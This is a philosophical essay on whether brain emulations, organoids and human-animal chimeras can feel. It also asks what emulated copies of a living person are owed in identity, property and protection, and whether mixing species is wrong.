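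Chalmers shows, though he doesn't claim a proof, that anyone who denies experience to the robot must accept either that experience disappears suddenly or that a rational person can be hopelessly wrong about his own headache. Both are hard to accept, but some philosophers will accept one of them because they find a conscious robot stranger. By the same reasoning, a large population passing messages in the pattern of a brain would be conscious. Ned Block thought this bizarre when he raised the example against functional theories. Chalmers answers that it is just as surprising that a mass of neurons is conscious.

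### Views on which biology is essential

Block, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao object to the procedure itself, arguing that no chip could do everything a neuron does. As Pober and Schwitzgebel summarize their case, a neuron's timing depends on the length of its branches, and its membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through the membranes of neighbouring cells and acts inside them. Blood flow and glia also make a difference, and many changes build up inside a cell long before they affect its firing. Probably only another living neuron could do all this. Pober and Schwitzgebel find the objection convincing, although they believe consciousness can exist in other materials.

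Chalmers had already answered that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, no silicon system has a brain's organisation, so his principle doesn't apply to silicon systems. This answer defends the principle, but the principle may then imply nothing about computers. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only neurons, glia and the like to have the organisation that consciousness needs.

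The objection is weaker against an emulation than against a chip. A chip in a living brain must release real nitric oxide, because the real cells next to it respond to the gas. In an emulation the neighbouring cells are simulated too, so the program only has to calculate how they would respond. The difficulty is then deciding how much detail to simulate. Linssen and Koene note that a 2008 plan for whole brain emulation considered eleven levels, from one equation for a whole population of neurons down to individual molecules. If Block and the others are right about neurons, a faithful emulation may need nearly molecular detail.

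Other biological views set conditions for consciousness that a more detailed emulation may not meet. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and that the brain's hardware may be essential to it. A computer can calculate how much of a chemical a synapse would release without releasing any. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thinks that consciousness may depend on the material of living things, and Godfrey-Smith has pointed to metabolism, the chemical work by which cells keep themselves going. An emulation could model every molecule involved in Ruth's metabolism without having a metabolism itself.

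Biological views fit the fact that every being widely accepted as conscious is alive. But all of those beings also have nervous systems organised for perceiving and acting, so this fact doesn't show whether life or that organisation is responsible for consciousness. A defender of a biological view still needs to explain why metabolism, rather than the organisation it supports, should produce experience.

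### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, gives a different reason to doubt that an emulation is conscious. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which a physical system as a whole shapes its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately, a quantity called phi. The theory does not require a conscious system to have living cells.

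In much of the brain, each neuron affects thousands of others and receives signals back from many of them. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and a clock advances the chip in tiny steps. The program may describe billions of feedback loops, but the processor has no matching physical loops. On this theory, an ordinary computer therefore has almost no consciousness, whether it runs Ruth or a spreadsheet. A perfect emulation could report a headache without having one. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch accept this result, but they would judge the same emulation differently on a machine whose physical parts were connected much as neurons are.

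Chalmers's argument can also be used against this theory. He also imagines tiny people, instead of chips, doing the neurons' work. They gradually take over each other's jobs, keeping written records of the state of every neuron, until one person does everything, like an ordinary processor working through its memory. If phi falls along the way while behaviour stays the same, some intermediate system will again be in Joe's position. Supporters can reply that experience depends on physical causes and effects, and that a system's reports about itself are a separate matter. But then they can't rely too heavily on people's reports when they test the theory on human brains. The theory is difficult to test in any case, because nobody can calculate phi for anything as large as a brain.

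### What aliens could show about silicon

Pober and Schwitzgebel avoid neural replacement altogether. They argue that consciousness is substrate flexible, meaning that it can occur in substantially different materials though not necessarily in all of them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand species capable of complex goals, communication and cooperation.
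2. Some of these species have a substantially different chemistry from life on Earth.
3. Some of the chemically different species are conscious.

The first premise needs only one technological civilisation in every billion galaxies, far below the usual scientific estimates. For the second, Pober and Schwitzgebel cite work on amino acids that life on Earth does not use, and on the possibility that carbon-based life in sulphuric acid might make wide use of silicon. The third depends on their Copernican principle of consciousness. Astronomers assume, until they learn otherwise, that Earth has no special place in the universe, and Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that people should likewise assume they aren't special among intelligent species in being conscious. If only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them, but they would be much less lucky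 if 20 per cent were. Pober and Schwitzgebel add that nobody has a good reason to think that the conscious species all share our chemistry.

This gives some support to the possibility of minds in other materials, but not much to the idea that emulations can feel. A creature with silicon in its proteins would still eat, grow and repair itself, so someone who thinks metabolism is essential could accept every step. Pober and Schwitzgebel also grant that humanlike consciousness may need humanlike biology, even if other kinds do not. That is a problem for emulations, because the best reason to think one feels anything is that it copies a human being.

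Pober thinks that people should assume present computer chips cannot support consciousness until they have a reason to believe otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we stop treating the material we are made of as special, ruling out silicon also needs an argument. Pober's default seems too strict for an emulation, because the copied organisation is some reason to think the chip can support consciousness. That does not make the default too strict for everything else that runs on a chip.

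Experts asked about the general possibility are more confident. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, 66 participants gave a median probability of 90 per cent that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The most common answer was 100 per cent. But someone could give that answer and still doubt that an ordinary computer running a scan of Ruth would feel anything.

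### Sandberg's principle

Researchers may have to decide how to treat an emulation long before anyone settles these questions. Sandberg proposed in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that they judge the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Under his proposal, they should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge, *Great suffering software!*).

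Sandberg offers this as a rule for acting under uncertainty and does not claim to know that emulations feel. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, researchers should not pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse either. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model. He would give an emulated person the same benefit of the doubt.

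The rule would have drawbacks if emulations feel nothing. A laboratory that studies chronic pain can't leave out the pain system, and one that gives every virtual mouse a painkiller may get different results. If the restrictions made virtual experiments as hard to approve as real ones, some researchers would go back to live mice, which do feel. The drawbacks could be greater with human emulations. Sandberg foresees damaged emulations that use up resources with no realistic hope of a cure, but that nobody is allowed to switch off because nobody is allowed to do that to a human patient in the same state.

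The rule may also protect an emulation too little. A bad scan could produce a mind with pains or confusions that the original never had, and researchers who checked only for the original's sufferings would miss them. The original's mental properties may also be uncertain. Someone who doesn't know whether a real fruit fly feels pain can't find out whether an emulated one does by comparing the two.

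### A calculation with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows what better technology can and cannot do about the uncertainty. The numbers are invented, and others could be just as reasonable.

Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that substrate does not matter, in the sense that the right organisation would bring feeling with it even on an ordinary computer. The remaining 0.4 covers the biological views and integrated information theory. She also thinks that, if substrate does not matter, there is a 0.5 chance that the scan captured enough detail. For simplicity, she assumes that if substrate does matter, the emulation feels nothing. The chance that it can feel is then

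0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

On these numbers, treating emulations as able to feel has a 70% chance of being a mistake, and treating them as unable to feel has a 30% chance.

If a better scan raises the second number to 0.9, the result is 0.54. A perfect scan gives the maximum, 0.6, because scanning doesn't affect the first number. Only an argument or discovery about consciousness, or a different kind of computer, could raise the first number. If 0.1 of her doubt comes from integrated information theory, for example, moving the emulation to hardware that meets the theory's requirements would raise the first number to 0.7.

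Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might start to learn something philosophically relevant once they could ask a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain. If the emulation answered fluently and in character without being trained to, that would be good evidence that the scan had captured a lot, and the second number in the calculation should rise. But a perfect copy of Ruth's organisation would say yes whether or not substrate matters, so its answer should not change the first number. Chalmers similarly says there is no point in performing his own experiment with the switch, because everyone knows what the man will report.

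The second number also depends on what the copy is for. Linssen and Koene warn that a scan which misses connections between neurons could erase or distort memories. An emulation might lose so many of Ruth's memories that her daughter wouldn't recognise her, and still feel pain, as people with severe amnesia do. An emulation may therefore need much less detail to feel than to be a good copy of Ruth.

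### Organoids reverse the problem

Brain organoids consist of living human neurons, so their substrate is not in doubt. Chomanski notes in passing that they may escape Mandelbaum's objections to emulation. They have the metabolism, chemical signals and nitric oxide that a computer only simulates, but they may lack a brain's organisation.

In the same calculation, the first number for an organoid is close to 1. The second might be about 0.02, an invented figure like the others, for a small piece of tissue alone in a dish. But the result is not capped at 0.6. If researchers grew larger organoids, joined several regions together and connected them to sensors, the chance of feeling could in principle rise almost to 1.

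Human origin is much weaker evidence of feeling in an organoid than in an emulation. The emulation inherits the arrangement of Ruth's neurons, which supported feeling in her, while an organoid grown from her skin inherits only her genes. Chalmers's principle is that a system with the same organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences, so it doesn't help with a small organoid, because nobody has found a conscious being organised like one. Sandberg's rule doesn't carry over either, because Ruth is not the organoid's original in the relevant sense, and it would be absurd to assume that a few millimetres of tissue had her mental properties.

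An organoid in a dish has no skin and no nerves to signal an injury. That counts against pain but doesn't rule it out, since people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Those people, however, have brains that developed in contact with a body. An organoid that has never had one may lack the circuits that make an experience unpleasant, if it has experiences at all. It also can't speak or pull away from a needle, so researchers have to judge from its structure and electrical activity, and their conclusion depends on which theory they use to interpret that evidence. Researchers who look for the functions of a mind will find few in an isolated organoid. According to integrated information theory, a densely connected piece of living tissue might have some experience even if it does nothing useful, while an emulation that can hold a conversation has almost none.

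The rats that received human organoids are an easier case because rats can feel without any human cells. The tissue joined circuits that already handled touch and reward. Researchers therefore have reason to worry about the animal's pain whether or not the tissue could feel on its own. They still need to find out whether the human cells have changed what the rat feels, which they can do by comparing its behaviour with that of other rats.

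## What is a copy owed because of the person it was copied from?

Ruth died before anyone scanned her brain, so she can't compete with her emulation for her name or her house. A scanner that did no damage would leave the original person alive to claim both. Nobody has built such a scanner, but suppose a clinic uses one on a woman called Helen and then runs the scan on two computers. Helen goes home to her husband. Both emulations, copy A and copy B, also remember lying down in the scanner and expect to go home to him.

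Some of what the copies might claim depends on whether either of them is the same person as Helen, just as the woman who goes home is the same person as the schoolgirl she once was. Being exactly like her is not enough, since two new coins can be exactly alike and still be two coins.

### Is either copy Helen?

On the biological account of personal identity, a person is a living human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. Helen is therefore the woman who got up from the scanner and went home, because she is the same organism that lay down in it. The copies are new beings who remember a life they haven't lived. If the scan had killed Helen, she would be dead, however many copies the clinic ran.

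On the psychological-continuity account, which goes back to the philosopher John Locke, a person lasts as long as later memories, beliefs, intentions and character continue the earlier ones. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, supports it with the case of someone who will have a massive stroke within twelve hours and lose many memories and much intelligence. Aliens can make a replica with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may survive. Most of the people Walker asked would rather the replica lived, and he thinks this is because more of what is essential to the person would survive in it.

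Helen's two copies make trouble for this account:

1. If psychological continuity is enough for identity, copy A is the woman who lay down in the scanner.
2. By the same reasoning, so is copy B.
3. If both are that woman, then copy A and copy B are one and the same person.
4. But the clinic could delete copy A while copy B went on talking, so they are not the same person.
5. Psychological continuity is therefore not enough for identity.

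Some defenders add that the continuity must not branch. On this view, Helen stopped existing when the clinic switched on the copies, even though the woman they were copied from was still alive. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested instead that a person is whoever continues her most closely. That would be the original woman, because she also has Helen's brain and body. But if the scan had killed Helen, the two copies would continue her equally closely, so neither would be her. If the clinic had then switched on only one copy, that copy would have been Helen, so her survival would depend on whether somebody switched on a second one.

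Walker answers by distinguishing types from tokens. My copy of *Hamlet* and yours are two tokens, or particular instances, of one type, the play. He proposes that the bodily view is right about tokens of a person and the psychological view is right about types. Both copies are then Helen as a type, while the woman at home is also the same token and has the better claim to be Helen. This distinction fits the case, but a type can't own a house or be anyone's wife. The copies also start to differ as soon as they see different rooms. Walker sets that aside by considering the instant they wake, but most claims last longer than that.

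Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which one person can have with several later people, rather than identity. He imagined surgeons moving each half of a man's brain into a different body, where it sustains his mental life. If only one transplant worked, the man would survive. If both worked, he couldn't be two people, yet his relation to each would be as good as if the other transplant had failed. Parfit thought that a double success could hardly be as bad as death.

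If Parfit is right, Helen doesn't need to know whether copy A is Helen to decide how to feel about its future. If the clinic told her before the scan that it would torture one of the copies, she could reasonably dread that almost as she would dread her own pain. In one of Parfit's stories, a scanner damages a traveller's heart, leaving him a few days to live, while his replica on Mars is healthy. Parfit thought having the replica was about as good for the traveller as ordinary survival. Many people can't believe this, because the traveller will still die on Earth, and hearing about his replica's plans may not console him much.

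### Which of Helen's claims pass to a copy?

Walker imagines that aliens have been secretly replacing everyone's body with an exact duplicate every night, to protect them from radiation. He expects that people who found out would go on raising their children, using their driving licences and teaching on the strength of their degrees. That seems right, but in his story only one person each morning has a claim to each life. If the clinic had destroyed Helen's brain while scanning it and had run only one copy, a court might treat that copy as Helen without doing much injustice to anyone but her heirs. But Helen is alive, so treating the copies as Helen would mean taking things from her.

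Copy A remembers buying the house, but Helen has never sold it or given it away. If remembering the purchase were enough for an equal share, Helen would lose two-thirds of her house if there were two copies and 99 per cent if there were ninety-nine. She could agree before the scan to give each copy a share, but the copies would then own their shares because of her gift, which she could also make to strangers.

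The name is easier to share. Copy A may call itself Helen, as many women do, as long as it doesn't use the name to access her money. Marriage requires the husband's consent, and Helen's husband consented to marry one woman. He doesn't owe copy A a marriage, though he may owe it kindness and an honest conversation, since it misses him as much as Helen would.

Whether a promise binds a copy depends on what the other person needs. If Helen borrowed £5,000 from her brother, he can collect it only once, and he should collect it from her. But if a friend told Helen a secret, both copies know it too. Copy A could not excuse publishing the secret by saying it had never personally promised anything. The friend has the same interest in silence whoever knows, so both copies have a duty to keep the secret, whether or not either of them is Helen.

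Punishment is a harder case. Walker describes a man called McCoy who wants to kill his rival and believes that he would survive as his own replica. If the law treats replicas as new people, McCoy can commit the murder and then step into a machine that destroys his body and builds a replica. The replica goes free because it did not exist at the time of the crime. Walker takes this as some reason to reject the bodily view. It is certainly a reason for a legislature to make such replicas liable, but that law could be useful even if the replica is not the person who committed the murder. Walker reaches a conclusion about identity by assuming, without argument, that practical ethics may settle a question that metaphysics leaves open.

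Suppose Helen poisoned a neighbour the week before her scan. The police can arrest her, so McCoy's way out isn't available. Parfit held that criminals deserve less punishment as their psychological connections to themselves at the time of the crime weaken, but copy A's connections are as strong as Helen's. It remembers buying the poison and may still be glad the neighbour is dead. If those connections are enough for guilt, one murder warrants three life sentences. Three conspirators can each get life for one murder, but each of them contributed to it. Copy A only woke up with a murderer's memories, which seems a reason to watch it closely rather than to punish it.

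None of this affects the copies' claim not to be killed. A confused patient who sincerely believes he owns a stranger's house has no right to live there, but he still has a right not to be killed. If copy A has Helen's self-awareness, reasoning and feelings, it is a person and has the claims any person has, including the claims not to be killed, tortured or forced to work. Three people can all have these claims in full, even though they can't each own the whole of the same house.

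Votes don't fit clearly on either side, because a person can claim one just by being an adult citizen, but each new voter dilutes everyone else's vote. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into a million people on 1 November. The next day they all claim unemployment benefit and vote, and on 3 November they merge again. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would have to change to prevent this. They suggest that a person who makes copies might have to share one vote with them.

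*3. Uploading*, an essay on an internet forum, extends this sharing to human rights and moral worth, so Helen and her copies would share one unit of worth. If they shared it equally, Helen's headache would matter a third as much once the clinic started its computers. That can't be right, because the headache itself would not have changed. It makes sense to divide a vote because a vote is a share in a joint decision, but that reason doesn't apply to pain.

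Lawmakers can also treat these claims separately. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can split up. They write about AI systems, but a legislature could use the same method to protect copy A from deletion without giving it Helen's house. Their view explains less well why the copy deserves protection, since torturing it would be wrong even if no society found it useful to say so.

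### Does being copyable lower a mind's status?

Someone might accept that copy A is a person and still think that it matters less than Helen, because the clinic can always make another. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that it should be possible to make an AI as unique and fragile as a human being. This is enough for their general argument, which requires only that some possible AIs be like us in every relevant way. But it doesn't answer the objection about copy A, which is neither unique nor fragile.

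Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a being that splits into five. If somebody kills one of the five ten minutes later, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split. But an artificial twin of an eighty-year-old woman might have a thousand years ahead of it while she has ten, so destroying the twin might be the greater loss. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure how to judge such cases, but they see no general reason to value AI lives less.

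These cases concern how much is lost when someone dies, which varies among human beings too. Most people think it is worse to die at twenty than at ninety, but don't conclude that old people have lower moral status. If the clinic deletes copy A ten minutes after it wakes, ten minutes of one person's experience are lost. After ten years, the loss would include friendships and work that copy B knows nothing about. But the clinic may not torture copy A even during those first ten minutes, and copy B's comfort would not lessen copy A's pain.

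Schwitzgebel and Garza also mention Grau's suggestion that copyable AIs might have a less vivid sense of the boundaries of the self. It might then be acceptable to sacrifice one of them for another, even though this is not acceptable with humans. But an emulation of Helen would have Helen's sense of self, including any reluctance to die for somebody who merely resembles her.

Being easy to pause doesn't lower a mind's status either. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law could recognise an AI as a person with a right to continued existence and still require an off-switch, as long as the switch saves the system's state and the shutdown is reversible. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Similarly, surgeons already cool some patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and those patients keep their rights throughout. A pause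 can still do harm. If the clinic suspended copy A for forty years, most of the people it loved might be dead when it woke.

Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, goes further and denies that software can ever have moral status. Anyone with the file can copy a program, reset it and run it again, whereas an organism keeps gaining experiences and forgetting old ones, and can't return to an earlier state. Organisms also organise themselves, while engineers impose a design on a computer. Belrose concludes that self-organising systems can be conscious but programmable mechanisms can't, however intelligent they seem.

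Belrose writes about AI, but the argument also applies to an emulation on an ordinary computer, which its operators could copy and reset like any other program. It does not apply to chimeras or organoids, because their living cells grow, change and die.

I don't think being copyable or resettable can disqualify a mind from moral status. If somebody invented a machine that built molecule-for-molecule replicas of people, like the one in Parfit's stories, Helen would become copyable too, but she would not matter less. Nor would copy A matter more if engineers locked its file to prevent copying. And a patient whose illness erases each day's memories overnight can still suffer during the day. Belrose could answer that the patient's body never returns to an earlier state, and that consciousness consists in this one-way process. But then the objection is that emulations can't feel, as biological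 views of consciousness also hold, and copyability is only a sign that they can't.

Belrose also argues that history matters, as it does in telling a banknote from a counterfeit. But an emulation's history differs from that of other software. Helen's habits of thought developed over decades, and the scan copied them into the computer without an engineer designing them. Copy A therefore has a better claim than a mind designed from scratch if a mind only has to have organised itself originally, but neither qualifies if a mind has to go on organising itself in living matter.

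Belrose's case rests partly on consequences. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce. Belrose treats such conclusions as a reason to reject the assumptions behind them. They are a good reason to think hard before making large numbers of emulations, but whether a being can suffer doesn't depend on how little energy it uses.

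In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue more narrowly that the kind of personhood that gives human beings inalienable rights, which they call "natural personhood", requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strongly good and bad experiences. They think present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that even if the leading systems were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind, increasingly so as the systems become more like swarms. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) adds that it would be inappropriate to rule out AI personhood merely because it runs on silicon.

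This doesn't exclude Helen's copies. If copy A is conscious as Helen is, it has a single continuing stream of experience and feelings as strong as hers. The two copies are not a swarm, since neither feels what the other feels. A company could create something closer to a swarm by starting ten thousand copies every morning, merging what they had learned and deleting them at night. They would last less than a day only because the company deleted them, and someone who will be killed tonight is no less a person this afternoon. If the copies merged every few seconds, though, it might no longer be clear how many people there were, and Hoel and Aguirre's doubt would apply.

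Hoel's warning that AIs could outvote humanity by cloning themselves applies to emulations. But he and Aguirre distinguish powers, such as voting and holding property, from protections, such as freedom from torture. Large numbers are a reason to limit only the powers. Hoel and Aguirre fear that granting almost any right would lead to granting the others. If they're correct, that may be a reason not to make the copies, but it can't justify torturing the ones that exist.

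### Makers' duties and the idea of a debt

Whether or not the clinic wronged Helen, it has put copy A in a difficult position. The copy wakes with an adult's plans but no money or legal identity, and remembers a home that belongs to someone else.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people who make a human-like AI owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they chose to create it and usually control some of its features and whether it can survive. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this to the relation between parent and child, though they think the relation between a god and its creature may be closer when the maker controls the AI's whole world and can adjust its mind. The makers must support the new being, or at least send it out with a fair chance of a satisfactory life, and they must not give it features that doom it to pointless misery.

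Their argument is about AIs, but it rests on creation and dependence, so it extends easily to emulations. The clinic chooses copy A's simulated body and surroundings, though it didn't choose Helen's character. It owes copy A a computer to run on and the truth about what copy A is. Because copy A is already an adult, the clinic has less excuse than a parent for making decisions on the copy's behalf. Helen may share these duties if she asked for the copies. The duties don't raise copy A's moral status, just as a parent's duties don't raise a child's.

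On the opposite view, a created mind is in its maker's debt. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a man who builds a human-like robot for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects, he replies that it owes him its life and should be grateful for the time it has had. He adds that he would never have built it if he had to maintain it forever. Some people defend killing a well-kept steer for meat in the same way, arguing that the rancher would not otherwise have raised it.

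Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether the argument works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the robot's case to that of a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday. The couple then decide to spend the money for his care on a boat instead, and because nobody else can easily take him, they kill him painlessly. The parents say they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. That would not excuse the killing even if it were true. The boy never agreed to their terms, and although he existed only because they chose to have him, killing him was a separate decision that they were free not to make.

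Copies raise a difficulty that children don't, because a copy may remember accepting terms. Suppose that before the scan, Helen signed a contract that required each copy to work unpaid for ten years and let the clinic delete any copy that refused. The contract fails whether or not copy A is Helen. If it isn't, she signed away somebody else's freedom. If it is, it agreed to the terms itself, but nobody should enforce a contract for slavery, or one that lets one party kill the other. A milder contract, such as one to repay the cost of the scan out of later earnings, might bind copy A if it is Helen but not otherwise.

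The duty to support copies could become expensive. Shulman and Bostrom warn that makers might keep producing digital minds until wages fell to the cost of running them. Helen's copies would compete for the same jobs, so each new one could make it harder for the others to support themselves. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss how societies might respond if people could have a baby every few minutes. They suggest requiring parents to post a bond to cover a child's needs before creating the child. A clinic could do the same for each copy before switching it on.

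A rat with some of Helen's neurons inherits none of her claims, because the cells carry no memories and the rat is a different organism. But the laboratory has a special responsibility for the rat's welfare, because it made the rat and controls nearly everything that happens to it. Someone who accepts the argument about the steer might say that the rat owes its life to the laboratory, but that argument assumes that the animal's life has been good overall, so it does not justify making a rat that lives in pain.

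## Is it wrong to cross the boundary of the human species?

Suppose a laboratory puts some of Helen's neurons into a rat. Helen has agreed, the rat lives comfortably, and nobody is worse off. Some people would still say that the laboratory should have kept the two species apart, which is the objection from species purity.

Few bioethicists call this the objection from species purity. Most who discuss it write about chimeras, and some about embryos that combine human and animal material. They ask whether making these is unnatural, blurs the identity of the human species, or breaks a taboo.

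### The Vatican's objection to mixed embryos

*Dignitas Personae* (2008), the Vatican doctrinal office's instruction on research and medicine at the beginning of life, condemns a technique called hybrid cloning. Scientists replace the nucleus of an animal egg with one from an ordinary human cell. The egg reprogrammes the human nucleus, and an embryo starts to grow. They can then take stem cells from the embryo without asking women to donate eggs. Nearly all the embryo's DNA is human, but a little animal DNA remains in its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy.

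The Vatican calls this an offence against human dignity because it mixes human and animal genetic material in a way "capable of disrupting the specific identity of man". "Specific" probably has its older meaning here, "belonging to the species". The Vatican also warns that the animal material might harm anyone who later received the cells. Good safety tests could address that health concern, but not the objection to mixing.

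That objection is narrower than it may seem. The Church holds that people owe a human embryo the respect they owe a child, so in its view the scientists are tampering with the make-up of a human being. A rat that receives neurons grown from Helen's skin was never a human being, and Helen's make-up doesn't change. A Catholic might object to the rat too, but would have to explain whose identity the neurons disrupt. The passage would be even harder to apply to an emulation, because a computer model contains no genetic elements to mix.

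### Where does the human species end?

If mixing species is wrong because it crosses a boundary, we should be able to say where that boundary is. In *Crossing Species Boundaries*, the article that began the debate about chimeras, Robert and Baylis (2003) looked for it in biology and did not find it.

Counts of biologists' definitions of a species range from nine to twenty-two. Taken literally, the test of interbreeding would make two neighbouring peoples separate species if they refused to intermarry for religious reasons, and it does not cover the many organisms that reproduce without sex. Shared ancestry is a vaguer test and harder to apply. A species can also be defined by a cluster of typical traits, none of which every member must have. Under this definition, a woman who has never been able to use language can count as human, but someone still has to decide which traits to include.

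Genes do not define the boundary either. Robert and Baylis report that nobody has identified a DNA sequence that all human beings share, and that the human genome differs from the chimpanzee's by no more than 1.2 to 1.6 per cent. They conclude that no existing concept of species justifies a boundary fixed enough to make crossing it a moral problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the fair reply that a concept can matter morally even when nobody can define it. Doctors and philosophers disagree about exactly when a life ends, yet it matters a great deal whether a patient is dead. Families and nations likewise give rise to special duties, although their membership shifts.

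The comparison with families doesn't establish that crossing the species boundary is wrong, however. A woman may have a duty to look after her relatives without having a duty to stop outsiders from marrying into the family, and when somebody marries in, she gains a relative without losing any. Humans may likewise owe each other a special loyalty, however biologists define the species, but it doesn't follow that they must keep human cells out of rats. An argument for that conclusion would also have to give a reason to think the boundary itself is worth guarding.

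### Is it wrong because it is unnatural?

One possible objection to crossing the boundary is that nature drew it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this argument from unnaturalness the most discussed objection to chimeras and the most often rejected.

The simplest argument against crossing species is that it is unnatural and that whatever is unnatural is wrong. But then a farmer who breeds a donkey with a mare to get a mule does wrong, and so does a gardener who crosses two kinds of lily. If "unnatural" means "due to human intervention", then everything people do is wrong, including making spectacles. Defenders of chimeras sometimes give a worse argument, that crossing species is natural because bacteria and viruses carry genes between species all the time. Bacteria and viruses do this, but that doesn't make it natural when people do it.

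A more careful objector could say that unnatural acts are wrong when they have bad consequences. Philosophers call this an extrinsic objection. A vet who tells an owner that her rabbit's diet is unnatural usually means that it will make the rabbit ill. Someone who objects to chimeras might similarly fear that a virus will pass from animal cells to human ones. Researchers have already seen a pig virus do this in an animal with both kinds of cell. That is a good reason for precautions, but it isn't an objection from species purity, because it no longer applies once the laboratory has dealt with the danger.

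An intrinsic objection, by contrast, is that the act itself is wrong. It may be wrong because it is unnatural, or because of something else it amounts to, as breaking a promise can be wrong because it betrays someone who relied on it. John Stuart Mill thought that many people who worried about interfering with nature were really worried about offending God. Robert and Baylis describe one religious argument, that a perfect world already contains every possible creature, so making a new one would imply that God had left something out. Other believers hold that God left the world unfinished so that people could help complete it. An atheist has no reason to accept either view, and a believer would need some way to choose between them.

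Someone who makes an intrinsic objection can still accept mules. She could say that unnaturalness counts against an act only in certain settings, or that a large enough benefit outweighs it, so that crossing the species boundary might be justified to find a treatment for brain disease but not to satisfy curiosity. She then has to explain why putting human neurons in a rat is wrong when breeding a mule is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Paul Thompson's observation that nobody has found a principled way to say why manipulating DNA is wrongly unnatural while ordinary breeding, computers and modern transport are not.

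The obvious explanation is that the rat involves human beings and the mule doesn't. This separates the two cases, but it makes naturalness irrelevant, since horses and donkeys are as natural as people. Robert and Baylis remark that nobody finds mules or hybrid rhododendrons monstrous, which suggests that people want to protect only the human boundary. Some defenders reply that they can feel the rat is wrong even if they can't say why, but whether such a feeling is evidence is a separate question.

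Taboo may explain the reaction better than nature does. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that people form taboos against things that do not fit their categories. A being that is neither clearly human nor clearly animal would fit badly into a very important pair of categories. But explaining why people object does not show that they are right. Robert and Baylis mention intersex people, who did not fit the categories of male and female. Others altered their bodies to make them fit, when it would have been better to change the categories.

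### Would mixed beings cause moral confusion?

Robert and Baylis suspected that people who talk about species boundaries are really worried about moral status, which people assign to human beings and to animals in different ways. A child has full moral status whether her parents wanted an heir, a playmate for her brother or a tissue donor for him. An animal's treatment depends largely on what people want it for, so one rabbit is kept as a pet and another is eaten.

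A being that was part human and part animal would not clearly fall under the rules for humans or the rules for animals. People would not know whether killing it for food was murder, or which research rules protected it. They might then ask whether being human is what gives anyone full moral status. Robert and Baylis write that this question threatens the social fabric, because countless institutions depend on the distinction between humans and animals.

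One such institution is patent law. In 1998, the biologist Stuart Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin tried to patent a wide range of chimeras made from human and animal embryonic cells. American law allowed patents on animals but not on human beings. A patent would let them stop other people from making the chimeras, and they hoped that a rejection would force the Patent Office to say which creatures count as human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the office rejected the application, partly because it covered human beings, but declined to explain how to tell whether a chimera was one. This left some confusion in the law but hardly threatened society.

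Robert and Baylis did not endorse the argument. They called moral confusion the most plausible objection to making part-human creatures, but wrote that they had taken no stance on whether anyone should forbid it. In *Revisiting Inexorable Moral Confusion About the Moral Status of Human–Nonhuman Chimeras* (2021), they described the argument as one they had sketched in 2003 without elaborating or defending it. Critics often attribute it to them anyway, which is understandable because one sentence of the 2003 article states without qualification that making such creatures "is objectionable" on this ground.

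Robert and Baylis consider two replies to the worry that chimeras would cause moral confusion. The first is that people are already confused about the moral status of embryos, apes and patients who will never regain consciousness, so a little more confusion may not matter. The second is that Western societies once denied full moral standing to women and black people and have since recognised the mistake, so perhaps they could also work out what they owe a chimera. Robert and Baylis accept both points but think they miss the issue, which is that many people feel threatened enough by the mixture to want it banned. That feeling could explain the desire for a ban, but it does little to justify one, since people have also felt threatened by interracial marriage.

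The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that moral confusion explains why people object to mixing species. It cites a 1987 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, in which people who thought it morally wrong to create cross-species plants or animals gave their reasons. Only 1 per cent mentioned harm to the environment and 8 per cent unforeseen consequences, while far more said that it was playing God or tampering with nature. Nobody seems to have mentioned moral confusion. The report came out long before anyone had put human stem cells into a mouse's brain, but it suggests that people who call mixing species unnatural may object for that very reason.

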